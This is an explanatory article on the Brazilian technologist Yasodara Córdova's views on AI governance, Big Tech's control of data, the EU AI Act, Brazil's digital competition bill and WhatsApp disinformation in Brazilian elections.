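# Yasodara Córdova on AI ethics, Big Tech power and the Global South

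## Who is Yasodara Córdova, and where has she set out her views?

Yasodara (Yaso) Córdova is a Brazilian technologist who works on digital identity, privacy, open data and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). She trained as an industrial designer, writes software, and has spent most of her career moving between governments, universities, companies and civil society groups. Since at least 2018 she has also argued publicly about who writes the rules for AI, why a few companies hold so much of the world's data, and what countries such as Brazil could build for themselves.

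The terms "algorithm" and "machine learning" recur in that argument. An algorithm is a series of steps that a computer follows to get from an input to a result, such as from someone's viewing history to a list of suggested videos. Algorithms are not new in computer science, but the Brazilian sociologist Jonas Valente, in *Apresentação do dossiê temático "Algoritmos, economia e poder"* (2020), links the recent attention they have received to the mass collection and automated processing of data. Machine learning is a way of building AI in which programmers give a program many examples instead of writing out every rule, and the program adjusts itself until its outputs fit the examples. Whoever holds the examples therefore has an advantage, and prejudices in the examples can pass into the finished system.

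AI ethics is the debate over how people should build and use AI, and the principles and codes that result. In *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?*, the Stanford researchers Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025) trace how its focus moved from "AI for good" to the fairness of algorithms and, more recently, to AI's effects across the world. Responsible AI (RAI) is narrower and refers to the practices an organisation uses to try to keep its own AI systems lawful, fair and safe. Big Tech means the few very large companies, mostly American, that run the main platforms, cloud services and AI systems. Córdova has used looser terms, speaking of "grandes monopólios" (large monopolies) in Portuguese and "global companies" in English.

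### From web standards to identity checks

Córdova worked with Brazilian ministries and the presidency on online public participation for more than eight years, partly as a United Nations consultant, according to the World Bank's speaker page *Yasodara Córdova*. She then became a web specialist at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets the web's technical standards, and helped write global technical rules before she began criticising how others write them. From the W3C's Brazilian office, she co-chaired a group on good practice in publishing data online. The Toda Peace Institute's author biography, *Yasodara Córdova*, adds that she took part in developing standards for web payments.

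In 2016 Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society selected Córdova as a fellow. She also led Operação Serenata de Amor, a Brazilian project that used AI to check politicians' spending, and presented it to Brazil's Congress in 2017. By 2018 she was a senior fellow at digital HKS, a technology project at the Harvard Kennedy School. That October she helped organise a workshop there on data and the Global South. The Berkman Klein Center's programme, *Big Data, Meager Returns?*, lists her as chair of the data governance session, which included a panellist from Uber.

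She had moved to the World Bank by November 2019, when a footnote in one of her publications gave that affiliation. The World Bank's author page *Yasodara Cordova* describes her work there as citizen engagement. *Yasodara Córdova*, a biography from Co-Develop, a fund she advises, also mentions projects against corruption among civil servants. She later returned to Harvard as a Mason fellow and holds a master's degree in public administration from the Kennedy School.

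Her next known employer was unico, a Brazilian identity-verification start-up where, according to Co-Develop, she was head of privacy research. In *Age verification, verifiable credentials, and the privacy tension rising from the debate*, a blog post under her nickname, yaso (2026), Córdova writes that she left a job in March 2025 after years in the "know your customer" industry, which checks people's identities before transactions go through. She specialised in biometrics, which identifies people by bodily features such as the face, and in "liveness" checks, which test whether a real person is in front of the camera. She does not name the employer, but the description fits unico.

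The same year, Brazil's Ministry of Justice invited Córdova onto the technical committee for a decree on protecting children online. In October 2025, the president of Dataprev, the state data company, brought her in to work on cybersecurity. She also lists TikTok on her website as a place she has worked, but gives no role or dates.

She also sits on the investment committee of Co-Develop, where she says she helps decide "what gets funded and why". Co-Develop funds digital public infrastructure, which means shared systems, such as identity or payments, run or governed for public purposes.

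### Inside the institutions she criticises

Córdova has worked for TikTok and Unico, both companies of the kind she criticises. TikTok is a large platform built around a recommendation algorithm, and such algorithms are a main target of her 2019 policy brief. Unico sells identity checks, and she now warns publicly about the data such checks leave behind. Harvard and the World Bank are different, because she does not attack either in the texts discussed here, though other critics do. Radiya-Dixit and Christin argue that much of the money for AI ethics comes from American companies and from international institutions in which the United States plays a leading part, and that this money pulls research towards American concerns. They name the World Bank among the institutions whose investment tends to follow that of the big companies.

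The jobs gave her knowledge that most critics of the industry lack. She writes in the yaso post that she knew Brazil would build a system of face and document scans, with the data passing through a commercial intermediary, if nobody objected, because she had just spent years building that kind of system. She could then object, first in the committee that was shaping the decree and later inside the state company that had to carry it out.

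They also gave her interests, which have changed. In answers published while she worked at unico, an identity verification company, she faulted Latin American organisations for careless handling of data and did not mention biometrics. She made her sharpest criticisms of biometrics after she left. The timing may mean little, since nobody had asked her about biometrics, but it is a reason not to read her earlier silence as approval.

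Since 2025 she has had a professional stake in public systems. She recommends that governments build them, went to work for Dataprev, a state company that was building one, and helps a fund, Co-Develop, choose which ones to finance. In the 2026 post she discloses her roles on the ministry committee and at Dataprev, but not her seat at Co-Develop. She also calls the legal framework "genuinely strong", but that judgment carries somewhat less weight because she helped to shape it.

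Still, it would be hard to attribute her views to whoever was paying her. She was already complaining about the unequal returns from data in 2018, while at Harvard, years before the dispute over identity checks. This argument is weaker for TikTok because, without dates for her time there, we can't tell whether she criticised the platforms before, during or after it.

### The texts

Córdova has not published a book or long essay setting out a theory of AI ethics, and the writing section of her website reads "In construction". The closest thing to a thesis on the site is her remark that systems holding data about people are "political objects", which people can deliberately redesign. Her more detailed views are scattered across short pieces for different audiences.

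*Weaponised Information in Brazil* (Casaes and Córdova, 2019), a policy brief on hate speech and disinformation around the country's 2018 elections, is by far the longest source. Córdova wrote it with Diego Casaes, and they do not say who drafted which parts, so its claims belong to both. *Entrevista com Yasodara Córdova* (Valente, 2020), an interview in the Brazilian journal EPTIC on algorithms, markets and bias, is more personal. The answers are her own, though Valente chose the topics.

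The format is tighter still on *Yasodara Cordova*, her page on MIT Sloan Management Review's responsible AI panel, where panellists respond to prepared statements with a paragraph or two of explanation. Córdova disagreed with all three statements, on international standards, the EU's AI Act and risk management. The page is undated, but it lists her employer as unico, which puts the answers before March 2025. The AI Act statement concerns requirements arriving over the following twelve months, which suggests about 2024.

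Two pieces on data and development cover the economic side of her views. *Big Data, Meager returns?* (Cordova, Porciuncula and Brebant, 2018) reports on the Harvard workshop. *Artificial Intelligence and the Need for Data Fairness in the Global South*, Cordova's undated essay on the blogging site Medium, makes her most direct case that poorer countries lack access to data about themselves.

| Text | Date | Form and length | Her position at the time |
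|---|---|---|---|
| Cordova | Undated | Blog essay | Not stated |
| Cordova and colleagues | 28 November 2018 | Workshop report with two co-authors | Harvard |
| Casaes and Córdova | November 2019 | Policy brief, roughly 8,000 words with notes | World Bank |
| Valente | May–August 2020 | Interview in Portuguese, six questions, under 1,000 words | Not stated |
| MIT Sloan Management Review | Undated, probably about 2024 | Three panel answers, under 500 words in all | Unico |
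| yaso | 11 April 2026 | Blog post, about 1,700 words | Co-Develop; at Dataprev from October 2025 |

The interview, the panel answers and the 2026 post total about 3,000 words over about six years. With so little text, a missing topic proves almost nothing. Córdova may, for example, have a developed view on the labour of the people who label training data but never have been asked about it. It is also easy to join a sentence from 2020 about music recommendations to one from 2026 about identity documents and credit her with a general theory she never stated.

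### What "Global South" means

The title of her Medium essay uses the term "Global South", which usually covers Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia and the Middle East (except Israel, Japan and South Korea), and Oceania (except Australia and New Zealand). The term only loosely follows latitude, since Mexico usually counts as South and Australia as North. Radiya-Dixit and Christin trace it to the American activist Carl Oglesby, who used it in a 1969 essay against the Vietnam War. It became more common in the 1980s, after the German politician Willy Brandt drew a line across the map between rich and poor countries. Many people came to prefer it to "Third World" and "developing countries", which rank nations more openly.

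Some scholars use "Global South" for a shared experience of colonialism and exploitation, wherever it occurs, so by their definition there are Souths inside the North and Norths inside the South. Stanford HAI's *Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy* (2025), a short brief by the same two researchers, gives the surveillance of immigrants in the United States as an example of that experience.

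To find out how people in AI ethics use the phrase, Radiya-Dixit and Christin contacted 60 scholars and practitioners whose work touches on global politics and interviewed 20 of them for 30 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees worked in ten countries, including Brazil. The researchers also read what the 20 had published online in English. Eighteen had used the phrase, but only two had done so in an openly critical way.

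In the interviews, though, many people criticized the term, and the researchers sorted their complaints into four groups. The first is that the term lumps together countries with very different power. One interviewee pointed out that China and India can bargain in ways that Ghana and Zimbabwe cannot. A Black Brazilian participant made the same objection about differences within a country, saying that those who get to speak for the Global South may be white elites from São Paulo, while Black Brazilians have more in common with lower castes in India than with those elites.

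The term is also shorthand for backwardness in AI and regulation. An Ethiopian researcher described a panel whose moderator kept asking about AI rules "in Africa", as if more than fifty countries shared one policy. A third complaint is that the term implies technological illiteracy. A Brazilian interviewee recalled that when police facial recognition led to unlawful arrests at a New Year celebration in Copacabana, the media reaction was that Brazilians did not know how to use the technology. Hardly anyone asked whether the police should have been using it at all. Finally, the term presents these countries as markets for technology from elsewhere. An Indian researcher gave the example of crime-prediction maps on sale in India despite poor location data for many areas.

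People keep using the term "Global South" despite its many faults, largely because editors and funders recognise it. A researcher based in Latin America said that it makes little sense when she lectures in Spanish, but that she needs it to publish in English. Radiya-Dixit and Christin acknowledge that the term has some political use, since it can help people win a grant or a seat at a negotiation. They doubt that a substitute such as "Majority World" would help, because a new label tends to pick up the old associations. They advise naming the specific region, country or community, and using a specific body of theory, such as anti-caste thought, to draw comparisons across borders. They also want funding that does not run through the United States.

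The sample of 20 is small, and the researchers acknowledge its biases. They interviewed only English speakers, 15 of whom held doctorates, and few people from government or business. They also recruited people who already wrote about global politics, the group most likely to have thought hard about the wording. The study therefore provides good evidence of the problems with the term, but only weak evidence of how many people object to it.

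Córdova's usage fits the pattern that the Latin American researcher described. "Global South" appears in the English pieces on data and development, one of which came out of a Harvard workshop. Speaking to Valente in Portuguese, she referred instead to "países colonizados tecnologicamente" (technologically colonised countries). In her panel answers she named Latin America, and in 2026 she wrote about Brazil and Europe. Her detailed evidence is nearly all Brazilian, and findings about Brazil may not apply to Ghana or Ecuador, because Brazil has more than 200 million people, a large technology sector and a state company able to build its own identity software.

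## Who writes the rules for AI, and who is left out?

Córdova does not say in any of the texts discussed here that the United States and Europe dominate AI ethics, though many critics of the field do. She comes closest in the 2018 workshop report, where she and her colleagues write that disparities between the North and the Global South are widening, and call AI an opportunity to "rethink policy frameworks". But they are writing about who gains economically from data, not about who drafts codes of conduct. Her views on the rules themselves come mostly from her answers to the responsible AI panel, where she complains that companies have little reason to follow existing global standards in places without laws of their own.

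### Why standards fail to reach some countries

MIT Sloan Management Review runs the panel with Boston Consulting Group. Córdova responded to one of its statements, that countries' codes of conduct and standards were already aligned well enough for global companies to practise responsible AI throughout their organisations. She answered that a global company faces several international standards and different laws in each country, and tends to put compliance with local law first, so it reacts to regulators instead of adopting responsible practices voluntarily. Where a country has no law on responsible AI, or no debate about one, the company may operate out of line with global standards until the country passes one. Responsible AI also takes effort and money, and she doubts that companies will manage it everywhere without an international framework that "actually impacts in revenue".

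This argument about incentives is plausible, but she names no company or country where it has happened. It also understates how much existing law usually covers AI in countries without an AI law. As MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management* points out, existing laws have no exemption for AI.

Córdova's answer on risk management suggests that once a law arrives, financial and reputational risks move closer to legal liability, and organisations slowly build the skills to deal with them. Privacy law, for example, led to the field of privacy engineering. But organisations needed nearly a decade of privacy regulation before they began to improve, and she is "not optimistic" that AI will go differently. Many organisations, particularly in Latin America, still govern their data poorly, although she calls the problem global. Most are comfortable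 collecting and sharing large amounts of unstructured data, with nobody clearly liable for it. She considers good data essential to limiting the harm AI does.

Córdova doesn't connect the two answers, but together they imply that a country that is slow to pass a law will stay exposed for a long time, both before the law passes and while companies learn to obey it.

Most of the panel shared her doubts. On alignment, 72% disagreed or strongly disagreed, 17% took neither side and 11% agreed, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Fragmented Landscape Is No Excuse for Global Companies*. The percentages fit a panel of 36, four of whom agreed. On whether organisations were expanding their risk management enough, 62% disagreed. These votes are the opinions of invited experts, many of them company executives, and don't measure what companies do.

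The few who disagreed with her had a reasonable point. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company Instalily, called waiting for perfect alignment "a cop-out", because global companies routinely cope with conflicting laws. Others said that the main codes already share themes such as fairness, transparency and privacy. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman replied, in effect, that people still disagree about what these words mean, since standards bodies have no common definition of fairness or safety. He worried that companies would pick the standards they liked. Nanjira Sambuli, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, came closer than Córdova to making a claim about power when she described "fierce geopolitical competition" over the codes.

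In 2025, Córdova answered another of the panel's questions, about whether the makers of general-purpose AI, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, can be held accountable for how they develop their products. Seventy-three per cent of the panel agreed that they can. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Hold General-Purpose AI Producers Accountable* does not report her vote, but quotes her supporting independent audits and external oversight, with compliance certificates and funding for privacy-preserving AI as incentives. This is consistent with her earlier remark about revenue, as she expects companies to behave better when outsiders check their work and when good behaviour is profitable.

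### Were companies ready for the EU AI Act?

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans some uses of AI and places duties on companies that make or use "high-risk" systems. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Organizations Face Challenges in Timely Compliance With the EU AI Act* gives the original timetable, under which the bans would apply after six months, the rules on generative AI after twelve, and most of the high-risk requirements after two years. On its panel, 47% disagreed that organisations would be ready for the requirements as they took effect over the next twelve months, 33% were neutral and 20% agreed.

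Córdova had practical doubts about the Act, because engineers would have to turn its new concepts into working features and few people understood both the technology and the law. She expected small and medium-sized organisations to struggle most. She thought incentives for start-ups that specialise in compliance might help, but not within a year.

The following January, days before the bans took effect, UNLEASH's *BCG* (2025) reported that 72% of executives said their organisations were unprepared for AI regulation. This is suggestive support for her view at best, because the figure covers AI regulation in general and BCG was promoting its own framework for managing AI risk. Her prediction that the rules would be hard to interpret is easier to support. According to the compliance firm Ethisphere, a company that retrains a supplier's model on its own data can turn from a "deployer" into a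 "provider" under the Act. The company may not realise that its status has changed, but it then has to assess, document and register the system.

BSR's *The EU AI Act* (2025) described how the EU might amend the law by reducing requirements, covering fewer companies or delaying deadlines. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, which had been due in August 2026. This fits Córdova's doubts but does not quite prove her right, because the panel's statement was about the first twelve months and the proposal concerned later requirements. Companies were also not solely to blame, since they could hardly prepare for unfinished requirements. Franziska Weindauer, who heads a German AI testing organisation, told the panel in 2024 that the Act's practical requirements were still under development.

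Evidence from Europe also supports her comparison with privacy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, and an analyst told CIO Dive that most organisations only started paying attention in the three months before. Most then failed to comply. So the slowness Córdova saw in Latin America is not unique to the region. But another panellist recalled that regulators took years to step up enforcement of the GDPR, so her "nearly a decade" may reflect slow regulators as much as slow companies. If so, a country that enforced its AI law from the start could do better than she expects.

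### Do the United States and Europe dominate?

Córdova takes the global standards as given and asks why companies ignore them, while other writers ask who wrote them. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Efforts In the Global South* (2024), from Brazil's Igarapé Institute, argues that a handful of wealthy countries and multinational companies dominate the debate on regulation and, by moving first, set standards for everyone else. Córdova's texts do not make this claim. Robert Muggah, who co-founded the institute, and co-authors (2023) had already written that the debate was taking place overwhelmingly in North America and Western Europe, so the two pieces are not independent of each other.

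The figure most often cited for this claim is old. It comes from a 2020 count, cited by Carnegie Endowment (2024), of 214 initiatives on AI ethics and governance. Of these, 58% came from Europe and North America, which have less than a fifth of the world's people. The other 42% is not all from the Global South, since it would include any initiatives from Japan, South Korea or Australia.

The number of documents has grown a great deal since then. According to Vijayakumar, by 2024 the Council of Europe's list of AI initiatives included over 450 that discuss ethical principles. Vijayakumar adds that several scholars see a near absence of Southern perspectives. The total isn't broken down by region, so it can't show whether the 58% has risen or fallen. ORF America's *Reframing AI Governance with LMIC-Led Leadership* concludes from two reviews of ethics documents, from 2019 and 2023, that Western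 Europe and North America still dominate. It finds Southern voices sparse, despite India's rapid progress in AI research. The evidence consistently suggests that the South is underrepresented, but it doesn't support citing 58% as a current figure.

Counting documents is also a crude way to measure power, because a university's list of principles counts the same as the EU AI Act, even though only the Act carries fines. Geography doesn't capture the role of companies either. In its 2025 article on accountability, MIT Sloan Management Review warned that the developers of general-purpose AI were overrepresented in the working groups shaping the EU's code of practice for their own products, partly because other businesses had stayed away. As a result, European firms that use AI but don't develop it were missing from the process.

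Who writes the rules for AI matters more if the same rules don't suit everyone. One argument that they don't is that risks differ from place to place. Tech Policy Press' *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* contends that job losses from AI, still largely speculative in the United States and Europe, are already apparent in the South, while countries with advanced AI industries worry mainly about misuse such as weaponisation. AI tools developed in one place can also work badly in another. The Carnegie Endowment recounts that Tanzania's government wanted AI to help it decide which roads to repair, but existing algorithms had been trained on smooth American and European roads, and over 95% of Tanzania's are partially paved dirt roads. A rule requiring developers to test their systems thoroughly, but only on American roads, would not have caught the problem.

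The South Centre's *AI and the Global South* (2026) accordingly recommends flexible rules that developing countries tailor to their own needs. This is in tension with Córdova's panel answer. Enforcement is the remedy when companies ignore global standards that suit a country, but stricter enforcement will not solve a country's main problems if the standards overlook them. She does not discuss this second possibility in her panel answers, although her wish for a "unified international framework" makes it important. A single framework would fix the inconsistency she complains about, but it would also give more power to whoever drafted it.

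### Getting a say in the rules

Png (2022) argues in *At the Tensions of South and North* that the usual answer to exclusion, inviting more people from the South to meetings, does not go far enough. In Png's view, this can leave in place monopolies over infrastructure and regulation, as well as harm to the workers and places that supply the AI industry. Png wants to restructure the process itself and sets out three roles for Southern participants. They can challenge arrangements that exclude them, contribute expertise on how risks appear locally, and offer other models of governance, such as cooperation among Southern countries. Córdova's work on a Brazilian decree is closest to the role of local expert, though she was advising her own government.

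Brazil shows that a country in the Global South can draft its own rules as well as comment on other people's. An interviewee in the Institute of Network Cultures' *Digital Tribulations 7* (2026), who had worked with the Brazilian Congress and civil society groups, described Brazil as one of the main states outside the EU to confront Big Tech, and pointed to its temporary ban on X, formerly Twitter. Brazil has also been writing an AI law, Bill 2338/2023, which would set the legal framework for using AI systems in the country. Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation, followed the bill through a temporary Senate committee, which approved a substitute text. The full Senate passed the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. Like the EU AI Act, the Senate's text sorts systems by risk, so even a bill written by Brazilians owes something to the EU. Whether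 that counts as domination or sensible borrowing depends on how free Brazil was to choose differently. Its willingness to block X, which few poorer countries could risk, suggests it had a fair amount of freedom.

The United Nations General Assembly has created a new global forum by resolution, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with a first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. Rein Tammsaar, a diplomat speaking at an event covered by Digital Watch's *AI That Empowers Safety Growth and Social Inclusion in Action*, listed member states' four priorities: trustworthy AI, closing gaps in capacity, governance across borders, and grounding AI in human rights and international law. Every UN member can take part, which is not true of the G7 or the EU. Civil society groups have had to organise to be heard. TEDIC, a digital rights group from Paraguay, describes in *Towards Building AI Governance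 from a Global South Perspective* how it joined coalitions drafting shared positions, and formally took up the work after a meeting at the AI summit in New Delhi.

The Dialogue, however, is a forum for discussion and cannot fine anyone. By Córdova's reasoning, a company would take notice only once governments had turned the discussion into law. A seat is most useful to countries with the means to do that, so closing gaps in capacity may matter more to poorer members than the other three priorities.

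### When European rules protect people elsewhere

Southern countries might still benefit from rules they had no part in writing. Scholars use the term "Brussels effect" for cases where other governments copy EU law, or companies apply it worldwide because one version of a product is cheaper than several. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability* notes one sign of copying: South Korea's AI law has requirements on explaining automated decisions similar to the EU's. One panellist also advised global companies to align with the strictest standards they face, which would extend European protections to countries with no AI law.

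Córdova expects companies to follow each country's law separately, and whether she is right probably depends on the duty in question. The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, which a researcher in Recife can read as easily as one in Paris. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation from an organisation that used a high-risk system to make a decision about them, but a bank can offer that in Paris and leave it out in Recife at almost no cost. Her argument is strongest for protections like this one, which people need when a system has refused them a loan or a benefit. But companies may not fully meet even the duty to publish summaries. Teemu Roos of the University of Helsinki told the MIT Sloan Management Review panel that the United States and China were unlikely to comply fully with Europe's rules.

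### The case for attending to highly capable AI

In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, lead authors Abungu and Iradukunda argue that Southern governments should themselves take up the subject of very powerful AI. Critics who say that risks differ by region sometimes treat worries about it as a Northern preoccupation. Abungu and Iradukunda would be hard to dismiss as outsiders to the South's concerns, since Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, an African research group on AI governance, although both also work or study at Cambridge or Harvard.

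One good reason to agree with them is that a cyberattack or an engineered disease produced with AI would not stay in the country that built the model, and states with fewer engineers and weaker hospitals would find it harder to recover. If their governments leave the subject to Washington, Brussels and Beijing, those capitals will also decide how much risk everyone else bears. But a small ministry has few specialists, and each one who follows frontier models is unavailable to deal with job losses or wrongful arrests. Pooling expertise across a region would ease this shortage. Some measures also address both kinds of harm, such as the independent audits that Córdova recommended in 2025, provided that auditors test for dangerous capabilities as well as for failures in the places where people will use the system.

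## How do data and algorithms concentrate power in a few companies?

Any country that writes its own rules has to enforce them against companies with far more money and engineers than its regulators have. Córdova's fullest account of how those companies became so powerful is her 2020 interview with Valente. She gave two reasons why algorithms can favour large monopolies, and in other answers described how algorithms reinforce prejudice and split audiences into closed groups. She made each point in only a few sentences and offered little evidence.

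### Are data like patents?

Her first reason is that the knowledge drawn from data accumulates in a few companies. In the usual version of this argument, a company with many users can see what they search for, buy and watch. It uses this to improve its product, which attracts more users, who produce more data. A start-up in Recife may have better engineers, but without users it can't learn the same things. Córdova compared the process to patents, which she said prevent innovation and new business in "technologically colonised" countries.

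The comparison is about half right. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, even if they came up with it independently. Nobody has that right over facts about what Brazilians like to watch, so a second company can collect them if it finds enough users. But a patent's owner has to publish how the invention works, and the right usually expires after twenty years. A company never has to publish what it has learned from its users, which makes that knowledge more like a trade secret. A latecomer may therefore be worse off than with a patent, with no document to study and no expiry date to wait for. But data go stale, so the lead lasts only while the company keeps collecting.

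Governments can sometimes force a patent's owner to license it to others. The nearest equivalents for data are rules that let users take their data to a competitor and rules that make competing services work together. Casaes and Córdova recommended the first kind in 2019.

### Big sellers, old prejudices and closed groups

Córdova's other reason is that algorithms favour "producers" who already sell a lot. Her example is YouTube, where beginners struggle to compete with the big channels. This is plausible, because a system that learns from clicks has more data on channels that are already popular. But this concentrates the market among video makers, which is different from concentrating power in YouTube, since the company can sell advertising whichever channel wins.

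Her policy brief with Casaes also contains counterexamples. They describe a YouTube channel with 275,000 subscribers that posted a video accusing the Indigenous leader Raoni Metuktire of a scheme to export gold to France. The video got over 460,000 views in less than two days. YouTube may generally favour big channels and still make some outsiders big, and Córdova has no figures on which effect is larger.

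Córdova told Valente that prejudice is older than the internet, and recommended Caroline Criado Perez's book *Invisible Women* on machines designed only for men. She said algorithms spread old prejudices faster and more widely, and a market made up of monopolies helps to "crystallise" them. She doesn't explain why monopoly matters here. Presumably, if everyone relies on one company's system, a person meets the same mistakes everywhere. In a similar example from the pandemic, she worried that employers and health insurers would later reuse data that labelled people as vulnerable to Covid, so that automation would make the disease's consequences worse.

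More competition would not necessarily help, because rival companies' systems will reproduce the same prejudices if they are trained on the same records. A monopoly can even fix some faults faster. When false cures for Zika and other diseases spread on WhatsApp, the company limited message forwarding, which changed the app for a huge number of people at once. The drawback is that WhatsApp made this decision alone, which is presumably why Córdova wants new institutions to stand between companies and society.

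"Jabá" is the Brazilian word for payments to radio stations to play particular songs. Córdova said algorithms now steer audiences instead, sorting people into small groups with shared tastes. As those tastes become more fixed, she argued, the groups overlap less and less, producing "a kind of digital feudalism". She acknowledged that the tools to analyse the effect on communications did not yet exist.

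One poll in the policy brief counts partly against her. During the 2018 election, a false story claimed that the left-wing candidate Fernando Haddad had planned a "gay kit" to teach children to be gay when he was education minister. Avaaz, the campaign group where Casaes worked, polled voters with the firm IDEA Big Data. Among supporters of Jair Bolsonaro, who won, 85.2% had seen the story and 83.7% of those believed it. Among Haddad's supporters, 61% had seen it but only 10.5% believed it. The story had reached most people in both camps, so the groups were not very closed, at least for a major political story. Television probably helped spread it, since Bolsonaro took a supposed copy of the book to an interview on Brazil's biggest channel.

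### The forecast about competition law

Córdova also told Valente that algorithms would "certainly" bring an update to antitrust law, which restrains companies with too much market power. This has happened in Europe. The EU's Digital Markets Act has been in force since 2024 and has led to large fines for Apple and Meta, according to La Nación's *Diputados de Brasil aprueban proyecto para regular la competencia en los mercados* (2026).

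Brazil is close to following. On 3 December 2026 the Chamber of Deputies passed a digital markets bill, PL 4675/25, and sent it to the Senate, according to the Chamber's *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*. The bill would create a digital markets unit inside Cade, the competition authority. Cade would first decide whether a corporate group is "systemically relevant". Only groups with annual revenue of at least R$50 billion worldwide (about US$9 billion) or R$5 billion in Brazil could qualify. Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft all easily meet this test.

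A group would also have to control either access to a digital ecosystem or how it works, and meet every criterion on a list. The criteria include market power from network effects (a service becomes more useful as more people join), other businesses' dependence on the group, and access to or control of a significant quantity of personal or commercial data. The data criterion is close to Córdova's point about knowledge piling up. Cade's tribunal could then impose special duties, such as accounting for how the group uses people's data and ranks products.

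Ribeiro (2026), in *House to vote on Big Tech rules*, explains that the main change is that Cade could impose rules before anyone proves that a company has broken the law. Deputies rejected an amendment that would have required a final conviction first, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*. They also voted down an attempt by the left-wing party PSOL to stop companies charging for interoperability, which means making their systems exchange data with other companies' systems. So the bill would allow something like the compulsory licensing of a patent, but a small Brazilian company might have to pay for interoperability.

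The bill may still fail. The Latin American Internet Association, which represents Google, Amazon and Meta, says that it copies the European model along with its risks for investment and innovation. The United States has already imposed several rounds of tariffs on Brazil and is considering more. In August, *Brazil Shelves Big Tech Antitrust Bill Under US Pressure* (Silva, 2026) reported that the government had paused the bill because of tariff threats, opposition manoeuvres and lobbying. *Brazil Narrows Big Tech Bill, Cuts Who It Covers* (Silva, 2026), published the same day, described the bill as narrowed, not dropped. The December vote shows that it survived, but companies could argue that they fall outside it because it covers only those that meet every criterion.

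Córdova was therefore right about the direction of the law, although Brazil's change is still only a bill. She was less clearly right about the cause. The duty to explain product rankings deals directly with algorithms, but most of the criteria concern a business's size and structure, and would make sense even for a company with very simple software.

### How WhatsApp became the default internet

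Under a zero-rating mobile plan, chosen apps do not use up the customer's data allowance. According to Casaes and Córdova, Facebook made deals with Brazilian phone companies so that Facebook and WhatsApp, and later Instagram, came installed on phones and were zero-rated. They regard this as a way around Brazil's rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike.

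The deals mattered because many Brazilians depended on their phones. According to the brief, 66% of the population had internet access, with 49% going online only by phone, and poorer people often had no computer. WhatsApp had 120 million users in a country of about 208 million, and people used it for music lessons, shopping and medical appointments.

WhatsApp messages were free, but looking up a story elsewhere used paid data, and a newspaper's website might also require a subscription. Misleading blogs had no paywall. Casaes and Córdova describe a network of 28 Facebook pages and 15 websites, run by a married couple, that drew 12.6 million interactions in 30 days. Facebook later removed the network.

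This is a good explanation of why poorer users might find it hard to check a rumour, but the brief does not compare people who had zero-rated plans with people who didn't. India's telecoms regulator banned zero-rating, as Data-Pop Alliance's *The High Cost of "Free" Data* recounts, but WhatsApp still became the dominant messaging app there. People join the app that their friends and family use. Zero-rating probably made poorer Brazilians more dependent on WhatsApp, but it can't fully explain the app's dominance.

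The recommendations are also somewhat inconsistent. Casaes and Córdova want the authorities to curb zero-rating, but they also want the telecoms regulator to arrange it for news outlets during elections, and they encourage phone companies to add media outlets to their free offers. Free news might be a sensible stopgap while WhatsApp is free. But someone would have to choose which outlets qualify, and that choice would be contentious in a country as polarised as the one they describe. They also ask newspapers to drop paywalls during elections, which avoids this problem at the newspapers' expense.

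### False names and false cures

The brief places some of the blame on the Brazilian state and phone companies. By law, every phone number must be linked to a CPF, a taxpayer number that Brazilians also use for many other purposes. CPFs are easy to obtain, so fraudsters registered phone lines to dead people or to "laranjas", often poor people who did not know that anyone was using their identity. They then ran automated WhatsApp accounts from those lines. The accounts could find groups to join because WhatsApp let group members post "invite links" on the web.

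The journalist Patrícia Campos Mello reported that up to 300,000 accounts might have spread disinformation and undeclared political advertising in this way. WhatsApp deleted nearly 1.5 million accounts around the election for automation or other abuses. Casaes and Córdova call for better checks on SIM card registration and for the law to protect phone numbers as personal data. These measures might have made the 2018 campaigns harder to run, though they would not reduce Big Tech's power much.

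YouTube paid video makers in dollars from advertising, which rewarded whatever held people's attention. Casaes and Córdova cite Harvard research from April 2019 that found YouTube's system learned to suggest far-right videos. *Fighting Zika with Honey*, a then-forthcoming study by Jonas Kaiser, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Córdova herself, analysed the videos that YouTube recommended in Brazil. Casaes and Córdova cite it for the claim that YouTube favours questionable health content, including pseudoscientific cures for Zika, dengue and malaria.

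An analysis of recommendations shows what the system offers people, but not how many watch or believe it. The researchers also concluded that if there is little content on a subject, YouTube "will recommend whatever is available, no matter the source", which makes the algorithm seem less at fault. Correcting the algorithm, as the brief asks platforms to do, would then achieve little until someone makes good videos about Zika in Portuguese. Making them is a job for health ministries and universities at least as much as for Google.

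### Does WhatsApp change what people believe?

Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) later tested part of this account in an experiment, reported in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*. They recruited more than 700 WhatsApp users before Brazil's 2022 presidential election and randomly chose some to turn off automatic downloads of images, video and audio for three weeks. These users kept the app and could still read text, but were told not to open media files by hand, and the researchers monitored whether they complied. The study targeted media files because most false rumours on WhatsApp spread in that form. All participants answered a survey a few days after the election.

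The people who had turned off downloads remembered fewer of the false rumours that had circulated, by 0.38 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in this group remembered fewer rumours than about 65% of the comparison group. They also remembered less true news, though that drop was much smaller. On average, they were no better at telling true from false, no less polarised and no happier.

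The average combines two opposite effects. People who had been getting political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at identifying false rumours, while those who rarely got political news there became worse.

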